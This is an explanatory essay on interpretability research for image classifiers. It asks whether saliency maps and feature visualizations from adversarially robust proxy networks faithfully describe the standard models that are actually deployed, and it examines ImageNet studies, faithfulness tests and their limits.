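# Do explanations from adversarially robust proxy models describe standard deployed models?

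## Robust proxies and what their explanations are taken to show

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose inner workings are mostly unreadable to people. Some researchers therefore study a different network, a *robust proxy*. The proxy has undergone adversarial training, which keeps its predictions stable when someone alters the picture very slightly and, as a side effect, makes its internal features much easier to visualise. The researchers then attribute the cues or faults they find in the proxy to the *deployed model*, the classifier whose behaviour somebody needs explained. Nearly all the evidence on whether this inference is legitimate comes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

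In a typical case, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, broke a robust classifier's score for the class "hummingbird" into components. They made a picture for each component by starting from plain grey and adjusting the pixels until the component contributed strongly. One of the pictures shows a bird feeder and no bird. The feeder comes from the training photographs of hummingbirds, 15% of which show a feeder and another 15% part of one. Suppose an engineer runs a different, more accurate classifier, trained on the same photographs in the ordinary way, and concludes from this picture that her classifier will also call a feeder with no bird a hummingbird. She may well be right, since several standard classifiers do make this mistake, but the picture alone does not show that hers does, because it depicts something inside a network she does not use.

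### Reading a classifier

A photograph $x$ passes through a stack of layers, and the last layer but one, the *penultimate layer*, turns it into a list of numbers $R(x)$, the network's representation of the photograph. In ResNet-50, the network that turns up most often in this work, the list has 2,048 entries, each the activation of one neuron. The literature calls these neurons *neural features*. The final layer only weighs them up. The score for class $k$ is

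$$f_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,R(x)_j+b_k,$$

where the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_k$ stay fixed after training. So if a person could say what each neuron responds to, the weights would tell them what counts towards "hummingbird". The difficulty lies in saying what a neuron responds to.

Most of the tools for this use gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the input lists, for every pixel, how much the score would move if that pixel changed a little. (Researchers also use the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong a prediction is.) Printed as an image, the gradient is the simplest kind of *saliency map*, a map of the pixels that matter. *Feature visualization* follows the gradient instead of printing it. The researcher picks neuron $i$, starts from a photograph or from random noise $x_0$, and searches for the change $\delta$ that makes

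$$R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

as large as possible. The altered image $x_0+\delta$ should then show whatever the neuron detects.

On a *standard model*, one trained only to predict correctly on unmodified pictures, both tools work poorly. The gradient looks like static, and the optimised image often looks like the starting image even though the neuron's activation has risen sharply.

### Adversarial training

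The disappointing pictures are closely related to *adversarial examples*, inputs that look almost identical to a natural photograph but that the network misclassifies. If invisible changes are enough to raise a score, optimising an image to raise that score will produce invisible changes. A researcher who wanted a picture of a hummingbird then gets the original photograph plus some noise.

Standard training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that objective:

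$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the small change $\delta$ to a training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network to reduce its average loss on these altered images. In practice, the inner step is a short gradient-based search that repeatedly shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and moves the image back within the allowed distance if it has gone outside. This simple search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that a better gradient-based search would not find a much higher loss, though it cannot rule out rare exceptions.

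The allowed distance $\varepsilon$, called the *robustness budget*, is meaningful only with a stated norm, the rule for measuring distance. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 in the $\ell_2$ norm. This norm is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget changes each value by less than 0.008, or about two of 255 brightness steps. A budget in the other common norm, $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to each value separately, and benchmarks usually set it at 4/255.

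These changes are tiny, but they make a standard network misclassify almost every image. Under attack with a budget of 3, the standard ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues fell from 76.13% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.13%, while the robust one fell from 57.90% to 35.16%. Robustness is a matter of degree, since even the robust network lost about two fifths of its correct answers at the budget it was trained against.

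### Gradients that people can read

Adversarial training began as a security measure. Its use for explanation goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which plotted the loss gradients of standard and robust networks after only scaling and clipping them. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted edges and other parts of the object that a person would also point to. Tsipras and colleagues then attacked both kinds of network with perturbations far larger than those used in training. The attacks produced noisy versions of the original photograph for standard networks, but images that people could take for members of another class for robust ones. They called these experiments exploratory, but the effect has held up and is now called *perceptually aligned gradients*.

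Their explanation is that people do not react to such small pixel changes either. A network forced to ignore these changes is more like human vision in that respect, and has to base its decisions on something larger. Aligned gradients also seem to lead to robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, without aiming at robustness, and the classifiers were substantially more robust.

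However, greater robustness does not always make explanations more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares input gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. The similarity rises with robustness, peaks at an intermediate level, and then falls. Choosing a proxy therefore includes choosing how robust to make it, and that choice affects how good the explanations look, independently of the deployed model. The effect also depends on the kind of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that for data other than images, robust features may not match patterns that people perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

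Calling a network with readable gradients "aligned" can also wrongly suggest that it sorts pictures the way people do. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims of human alignment in robust vision models rested mostly on visualizations. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) later ran a behavioural test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

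The chance-level scores are weak evidence against the four classifiers, because on each of these pictures one classifier must agree with the participant and the other must be wrong. The four scores therefore average about 50% however human-like the classifiers are, and they show only that none of the four stood out from the rest. The result for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore have something in common with human vision, but much less than their gradients suggest.

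### What inversion showed

Tsipras and colleagues had looked at the network from the input side. Engstrom and colleagues went to the penultimate layer and asked how much of a picture one can recover from $R(x)$ alone. They took a source picture $x_1$ and an unrelated target $x_2$, and searched for the change to the source that brings its representation as close as possible to that of the target:

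$$x_1' = x_1+\arg\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

If the representation records what a person would call the content of the picture, $x_1'$ ought to end up looking like the target.

For the standard ResNet-50, the two representations nearly matched, but $x_1'$ still looked like the source. Two images that look nothing alike can therefore have nearly the same final-layer representation. For the robust ResNet-50, the same search produced images that resembled the target in their main features. This also worked when the search started from random noise, and when the target came from a class the network had never trained on. Most of the main results come from a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect", but the full ImageNet gave nearly the same images.

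Much of this evidence consists of looking at images and finding them convincing, but one experiment was quantitative. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the source picture. A short move was enough to get close to the target's representation in the standard network, but in the robust network the move had to be much larger than the training budget of 3. This rules out the possibility that adversarial training merely protects a small ball around each photograph and leaves everything outside it unchanged.

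Feature visualization improved in the same way. When Engstrom and colleagues optimised images to activate single neurons of the robust network as strongly as possible, recognisable features appeared, such as stripes or red limbs. A given neuron produced the same feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that feature. Researchers could already get better-looking images from standard networks by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images, but then nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the constraints. The robust network doesn't need these constraints, so Engstrom and colleagues could say that their visualizations depend on the model alone.

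That is a good argument for trusting a visualization of the robust network, but it does not carry over to using that network as a proxy for a standard one. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior, a preference for human-like features that the developer builds in. Adversarial training applies this preference when training the network, rather than when generating the picture, as earlier methods did. Someone who wants to understand a standard network, which never had this training, must therefore still work out how much of the picture reflects that network and how much reflects the preference.

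Researchers have nonetheless used robust models as proxies, for understandable reasons. Neuhaus and colleagues used one because their visualization procedure would have produced meaningless adversarial noise on a non-robust network. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used the features of a robust ResNet-50 to describe the failures of a standard one. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) explicitly generalized from a robust model to others, inspecting the neurons of a single adversarially trained network to learn the features "any general model may rely upon".

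### The price in accuracy

A robust proxy is less accurate than the model it stands in for. The robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues scored 57.90% on ImageNet, against 76.13% for its standard counterpart. Other robust ResNet-50s are not much better. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) lists three, the best at 63.9% and the other two between 53.8% and 62.4%. The gap is much larger for strong standard models. In the comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues, the robust network they explain reaches 57.4%, while the standard classifiers, trained on the same data or pretrained on larger collections and then fine-tuned, mostly score around 85% or more, with the best at 89.8%.

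Adversarial training lowers accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports an accuracy of 79.0% for a ResNet-50 with no adversarial training, 79.3% at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, 77.2% at 0.5, 74.3% at 1 and 69.9% at 3. Accuracy barely changes at the smallest budget but falls by 9.1 points at 3, the budget that Engstrom and colleagues used, and Singla and colleagues after them.

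Robust models have improved since those ResNet-50s, so better proxies are available, but they are still generally less accurate than standard models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 30 robust ImageNet models on a public leaderboard and found a mean accuracy of 73.12%, with 77.94% for the ten most robust. The best standard model scores 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from comparing old designs with new ones, so Bunzel also matched each robust model with a standard model of the same architecture. The mean gap was then 8.5 points, and the robust model was more accurate in only one pair, by 0.39 points.

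Some of the accuracy gap between robust and standard models may never close. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack, because the most predictive information is in *non-robust features*, patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Whether photographs resemble this task is an empirical question.

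If one classifier is right on 76 of 100 pictures and another is right on 58 of the same 100, the first must be right on at least 18 that the second gets wrong. By the same arithmetic, the robust ResNet-50 of Neuhaus and colleagues must give a different answer from the 89.8% model on at least 32 pictures in 100. An explanation of the proxy's errors on pictures that the deployed model classifies correctly cannot diagnose an error in the deployed model.

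### Proxies, surrogates and helpers

Explaining one model through another is an old idea, but the usual methods fit the second model to the outputs of the first, a safeguard that robust proxies lack. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) defines a *surrogate* as an interpretable approximation of a complex model. People mostly use surrogates to explain single predictions. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, makes many altered copies of one input, records the deployed model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. Distillation does something similar on a larger scale by training a second network to reproduce the outputs of the first.

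In both cases the deployed model's answers are the training target. Training penalizes the surrogate for departing from those answers, and any remaining disagreement can be measured. For networks that classify graphs, *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares the surrogate and the original on accuracy, individual predictions and the explanations that a gradient method gives for each. Agreement in outputs does not prove that the two models reach them for the same reasons, but it does limit how far the surrogate can differ from the original.

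A robust proxy is trained on the dataset's labels, without using the deployed model. At most, the two models share training photographs and an architecture. Replacing the deployed model with another classifier would not change the proxy's training, so the proxy would give the same explanation for both classifiers.

A robust network can also help to produce an explanation of a standard one. This is common in work on *counterfactual explanations*, which are edited images that show what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) found that a standard classifier's gradients produced hardly any visible edit, so they adjusted a robust classifier's gradient to lie within a fixed angle of the standard classifier's. The resulting direction always raises the standard classifier's score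 for the new class, which makes the edit relevant to that classifier. A study of eye scans, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), used the same method after the standard classifier's gradients had produced barely visible lesions.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that, while 100 counterfactual images were being generated, the gradients of the standard and robust classifiers were more than 60 degrees apart in about 97.7% of pairs. Removing the standard classifier changed the edited images only marginally. The paper concludes that the edits cannot be attributed to the standard classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) adds a control, a classifier with random outputs. Its gradients carry no information about any class, yet the method still produced meaningful edits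 because the robust classifier supplied the direction. Since the method gives sensible explanations even for a random classifier, its explanations are poor evidence about a trained one.

Despite this, researchers still use robust proxies to explain standard models. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) build a path of generated images from the original picture to one of the new class. They use the layers of a robust network to measure the path's length, and shorten the path while ensuring that the classifier under study still assigns the final image to the new class. They say they want to explain standard models, not robust ones.

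### Three things a finding might mean

"The classifier relies on bird feeders" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion about proxies comes from running them together.

The weakest claim is a *data claim*, that feeders occur in the pictures and the deployed model's errors correlate with their presence or absence. Establishing it requires a feeder detector and a list of the deployed model's mistakes. A neuron in a robust network can serve as the detector even if the deployed model contains nothing like that neuron. Singla and colleagues write that when the model under inspection is not robust, one can treat the extracted features as "attributes of the data" and not necessarily as part of that model's own representation.

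A *behaviour claim* is that adding or removing the feeder, while keeping the rest of the picture the same, causes the deployed model's output to change. A *mechanism claim* is that the deployed model represents feeders somewhere in its layers and uses that representation to reach its answer.

The data claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the deployed model was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset with a separate class for bird feeders, and has learned to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds, though such training does not guarantee this. Suppose also that people tend to photograph their feeders through a kitchen window, so the birds come out small and blurred. The model will then miss more hummingbirds in pictures with feeders. A feeder neuron in a robust proxy will pick out exactly these pictures, and the model's error rate on them will be well above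 average, so the data claim holds. But painting out the feeder alone would not correct the errors, while replacing the blurred bird with a large, sharp one would, even with the feeder still in place. The errors are therefore caused by the small, blurred birds, not by the feeders or any representation of feeders inside the model.

A claim about a model's behaviour can also be true even if the claim about mechanism that seems to go with it is false. Hummingbird feeders often have red plastic parts that imitate flowers, and Neuhaus and colleagues note that their visualization of the feeder component also shows features of red flowers. A deployed model might respond to saturated red blobs against green and have no feature for feeders. Removing the feeder from an image would change that model's answer, but so would removing a hibiscus.

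Which claim matters depends on what the engineer intends to do. If she wants to know which photographs to collect more of, the data claim may be all she needs, and in the kitchen-window case she would be right to conclude from it that she should get more pictures of feeders with small birds. If she wants to predict what happens when a customer points the camera at an empty feeder, she needs the behaviour claim. If she wants to remove the fault by editing the network's internals, she needs the mechanism claim or something near it.

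### The argument in four premises

Written out, the engineer's reasoning from the proxy to her own classifier looks like this:

1. The explanation is faithful to the proxy. The component labelled "feeder" does respond to feeders, and the proxy's score for "hummingbird" does depend on it.
2. The deployed model has picked up the same feature.
3. The deployed model relies on the feature about as strongly as the proxy does.
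4. The cues that the deployed model uses and the proxy does not use make no difference to the diagnosis.
5. Therefore the deployed model has the fault found in the proxy, to about the same degree, and the proxy's explanation covers what the engineer needs to know about it.

Few people would state all of these premises explicitly, and weaker conclusions require fewer of them. Compiling a list of possible faults to check requires none, because even an unfaithful explanation may happen to identify a real fault. Concluding that the deployed model has the fault requires that the proxy's explanation be faithful and that both models use the feature. Judging how serious the fault is also requires that the deployed model rely on the feature about as strongly as the proxy does. The premise about missing cues is easy to overlook when the proxy has revealed a fault, but it matters most when the proxy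 has revealed none and someone proposes to approve the deployed model on that basis.

Wang and colleagues rely on the best reason to believe that the two models share features, which is that spurious correlations come from the training data and both models train on the same data. This argument is quite persuasive for a bird feeder. Changing each pixel value by two brightness steps cannot erase a large, colourful feeder, so neither the proxy's adversarial training nor the deployed model's ordinary training penalizes relying on it.

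The paper that drew attention to readable gradients supports the other side. Tsipras and colleagues attribute robust classifiers' loss of accuracy to their learning "fundamentally different feature representations" from standard ones. If that holds generally, the property that makes the proxy readable also makes it a different kind of classifier. The two positions are compatible if the models share their large, visible cues and differ in the fine ones, which seems the most natural guess. Even then, the two models may not rely on the shared cues equally. A proxy that has given up the fine cues must classify using those that remain, and it could easily rely on the feeder more than the deployed model does.

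## Whether readable explanations are faithful even to the robust model

The engineer first assumes that the explanation is faithful to the proxy, meaning that it shows what the proxy relies on. Readability is poor evidence for this. People judge a saliency map by whether it marks what they would have looked at themselves, and a map can do that without having anything to do with the network. A hand-drawn outline of the hummingbird would look like an excellent explanation of any bird classifier. Conversely, a map that looks like static may accurately describe a network that responds to static. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) makes the same point about stability, that a correct explanation of an unstable model must also be unstable.

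### What a gradient leaves open

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that one can change a classifier's gradients at will without changing any of its predictions. A classifier converts its scores $f_i(x)$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every score. Each exponential gains the factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

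$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g$ to every class score before the softmax leaves the probabilities, accuracy and loss unchanged. But it changes the gradient of the score for class $i$ from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$, and $g$ is arbitrary, so the saliency map can show almost anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. Heatmaps computed from the scores were strongly distorted, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

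This trick does not change the gradient of the loss. For class $i$ that gradient equals $-\nabla f_i+\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$, and since the probabilities $p_j$ sum to one, the two contributions of $\nabla g$ cancel. But a fine ripple can still change it. Adding $a\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes the loss by at most $a$, while the slope of the ripple can reach $ma$, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $m$. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when a network is very confident, its loss gradient is close to zero, so random noise from training can easily swamp it. A good classifier can therefore have a gradient that looks like noise.

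The gradients of real standard models may still be meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that these gradients have as much structure as they do when they could have none. The argument also applies to robust models. Adversarial training works on the loss, so adding $g$ to every score leaves a robust network exactly as robust as before, and the ripple raises its worst-case loss by at most $a$. Robustness therefore doesn't guarantee a clean gradient, and something else must explain the clean gradients that robust networks do have.

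Explanations based on neurons are also affected. Setting $g(x)=c\,R(x)_j$ adds a constant $c$ to neuron $j$'s weight in every class. The predictions stay the same, but a larger $c$ can increase neuron $j$'s contribution to the "hummingbird" score by any amount. The claim that a feeder neuron contributes strongly to "hummingbird" is therefore meaningful only relative to what the same neuron contributes to other classes.

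Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the structure arises because a classifier's scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient points towards more typical images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks with penalties that improved this implicit model and another with a penalty that worsened it. They then used each network's gradients to explain the same standard network, replacing the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measuring the standard network's accuracy. The improved networks' gradients identified expendable pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did.

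This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a proxy, but the improved networks were not adversarially trained, and Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect. The test is also easy, because finding pixels that a classifier can do without mostly means finding the background, and the hand-drawn outline would do that well. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such maps reflect the network's implicit model of the data rather than how it tells classes apart.

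### Why robust gradients look clean

Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, the *data manifold*, inside a much larger space. Some small changes to a photograph, such as slightly shifting a wing, stay on the surface, but most, such as adding static, leave it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* attributes clean gradients to *off-manifold robustness*, meaning that a network reacts less to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it.

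The link to gradients is simple. For small random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output changes by about $u\cdot\nabla f$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise contains only off-surface directions, the mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$ is the part of the gradient that sticks out of the surface. Dividing one by the other gives

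$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

So a network is insensitive to off-surface noise if and only if its gradient lies along the surface. Such a gradient is a plausible change to a photograph, which is why it looks like a photograph.

Training for robustness penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, so it is less obvious why it should have this effect. The paper argues that a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity to off-surface changes without losing accuracy on the training photographs. Training should therefore reduce off-surface sensitivity first. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, are consistent with this. As robustness training became stronger, sensitivity to off-surface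 noise fell steadily while sensitivity along the surface hardly changed. When the training became stronger still, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. The paper acknowledges that it has no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

A gradient that lies along the surface may not faithfully reflect the network's reasons. The paper proves that the gradient of the best possible classifier marks only the *signal*, the parts of an image that carry information about the label. But a bird feeder carries information about the label "hummingbird", so it counts as signal. A high score on the paper's measure of alignment doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a gradient could closely resemble the data yet misrepresent which parts of a photograph decided the classification.

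*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gives a geometric account that is more closely tied to the classifier's decisions. In a two-class linear classifier, the boundary between the classes is flat, and the gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere. Many neural networks are made up of linear pieces. Within a piece, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if that piece covered the whole input space. If the real boundary lies in another piece with a different slope, the gradient describes a boundary that the network does not have.

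This can't go far wrong if the gradient changes slowly. Let $x'$ be the boundary point closest to $x$, let $n$ be the gradient there, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Then

$$\|n-\nabla f(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs with the gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.41 for a robust one with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

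The difference is large, but part of it may reflect smaller gradients in the robust network. Two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, so these figures mix direction with length. The comparison also used the gradient of a single score. With many classes, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is where $f_i=f_j$, and the perpendicular to it is $\nabla f_i-\nabla f_j$. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the robust network's gradient stays steady on the way to the boundary, but weaker evidence that the gradient is perpendicular to it.

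A steadier gradient is valuable in itself because it remains accurate over a longer distance. With the same $\lambda$, the gradient predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$ with an error of at most $\lambda\|\delta\|^2/2$. A robust network's gradient therefore does constrain what the network does near a photograph, but only very near it. Suppose a feeder fills a tenth of a 224 by 224 colour image, and painting it out changes each value there by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The $\ell_2$ size of that change is about 37, or twelve times the budget of 3. A gradient that is reliable within the budget may be useless for predicting the effect of removing the feeder.

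Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also measured the share of each map that falls inside a box people had drawn around the object. For the plain gradient, it was 0.47 on the standard network and 0.60 on the robust one. They treat this share as a measure of accuracy, though they acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect. The larger problem is that a faithful map should score badly if the network relies on something outside the box, such as a feeder. Part of the improvement also doesn't require a robust network, since averaging the standard network's gradients along the line from the photograph to its nearest adversarial example raised the share from 0.47 to 0.54.

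### Removing the pixels that a map marks

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how much accuracy suffers. The difficulty is that a photograph full of black holes is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. Shah and colleagues dealt with this by retraining. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top $k$ per cent of pixels left visible and the other with only the bottom $k$ per cent. They then trained a fresh network of the same architecture on each dataset and compared the results:

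$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a good ranking scores well above zero.

For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. The robust versions scored above zero at every $k$ below 100%, and a larger training budget raised the score further. At a $k$ of 20%, three other architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training. However, the standard gradients of a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers scored above zero throughout, although its robust counterparts scored 10 to 30 points higher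 when $k$ was 10%.

These accuracies were measured on the newly trained networks, not on the network whose gradients ranked the pixels. DiffROAR therefore shows that robust gradients highlight informative pixels. Concluding that the robust network uses those pixels requires assuming that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues call the main limitation of their method. The hand-drawn outline would probably score well too. Results without retraining were less consistent. The ResNets still showed the contrast between standard and robust networks, but among the simpler networks both kinds passed.

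Shah and colleagues therefore also built images in which they knew which part determined the label. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern in random order. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. The standard networks' gradients nonetheless highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

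When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard gradients also marked only the digit. They concluded that a standard gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, and called this *feature leakage*. The standard gradient is accurate in one sense, because drawing a digit over the pattern could well change the output. But it misleads anyone who reads it as a map of what determined the output for a particular image, and the robust gradient avoids that error. The experiment is good evidence for the engineer's premise because the researchers knew what the networks were using, although the images are far simpler than photographs.

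More recent tests are less favourable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the photograph. It scored both with ROAD, a measure that replaces the highest-ranked pixels and records how fast the network's accuracy falls without retraining. A higher score means that accuracy falls faster and the map is therefore more faithful.

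| Dataset | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, robust | Integrated Gradients, standard | Integrated Gradients, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training barely improved the faithfulness of the plain gradient, but it improved that of Integrated Gradients on two of the three datasets. The ImageNette results are weak evidence about robust networks for both methods, because the adversarially trained network there was only 12.2% accurate under attack. In one comparison in *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision models for vehicles, adversarially trained networks had the least faithful plain gradients of all the networks tested. In another comparison in that study, which averaged gradients over noisy copies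 of the image, adversarial training improved faithfulness.

ROAD comes closer than DiffROAR to measuring what the original network uses, but it has a weakness when comparing two networks. A robust network may lose less accuracy when pixels are replaced, whichever map is used to select them, and its map would then look less faithful than it is. Srinivas and Fleuret ran into a similar problem, so they tested all their maps on one network. Removal tests also tend to give inconsistent results. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes conflicting rankings from four such tests, and a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that beats leading methods on existing measures. On balance, robust gradients seem better at locating informative pixels, but their advantage in predicting how the robust network itself will react is small and depends on the method.

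Robust training raises people's confidence in the maps much more than it raises the maps' faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradients for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network each map came from. When asked whether they trusted the classification based on the explanation, the students gave an average agreement rating of 2.02 out of 5 for standard networks and 3.08 for robust ones. The plain gradient's ROAD score had changed only from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and the robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate. Much of the students' extra trust when shown the cleaner maps was therefore not justified by either faithfulness or accuracy.

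### Whether a feature visualization can be trusted

The bird feeder picture of Neuhaus and colleagues is a feature visualization, and feature visualizations can be made to misrepresent what a unit detects in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a circuit into a standard ImageNet network that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an image made by optimisation. For photographs, the circuit passes on the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and for optimised images, that of a unit that responds to doughnuts, so the visualization of a feather detector shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualizations of the entire last layer this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy,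 by adding units that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the extreme activations that visualizations reach.

The more relevant result concerns an unmodified network, since an engineer is unlikely to sabotage her own proxy. Geirhos and colleagues used the network to generate visualizations of various classes, then compared the activations these caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 over the first two thirds of the layers, which means the network processed them there much as it would photographs of a different class. The similarity rose only in the last third.

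Geirhos and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution. A visualization shows where a neuron's activation is highest, but we can infer very little from that peak about its activation on other images. They prove that, for neural networks in general, someone who knows both the highest and lowest points still cannot reliably predict whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, a neuron could peak on a bird feeder and still respond mostly to red flowers at the moderate activation levels that ordinary photographs produce.

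All of these experiments used standard networks, so the criticism may not apply to robust ones. Robust networks might well do better on the layer-by-layer comparison. Engstrom and colleagues found that the photographs that most activate a robust neuron contain the feature shown in its visualization, but that check covers only the neuron's strongest activations.

The theory has an exception for neurons whose activation changes slowly enough from image to image. Robust networks are probably closer to this exception than standard ones, but nowhere near close enough for its guarantee to apply. If a neuron's activation, scaled to run from 0 to 1, can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it must stay above one half everywhere within $1/(2L)$ of its peak. With a small enough $L$, the peak therefore helps predict the activation on new images. To cover ordinary photographs, this radius must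 be comparable to the distances between images. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can be up to 388 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, while the usual training budget is 3. Adversarial training also limits the loss around training photographs, rather than directly limiting one neuron's activation around a synthetic picture.

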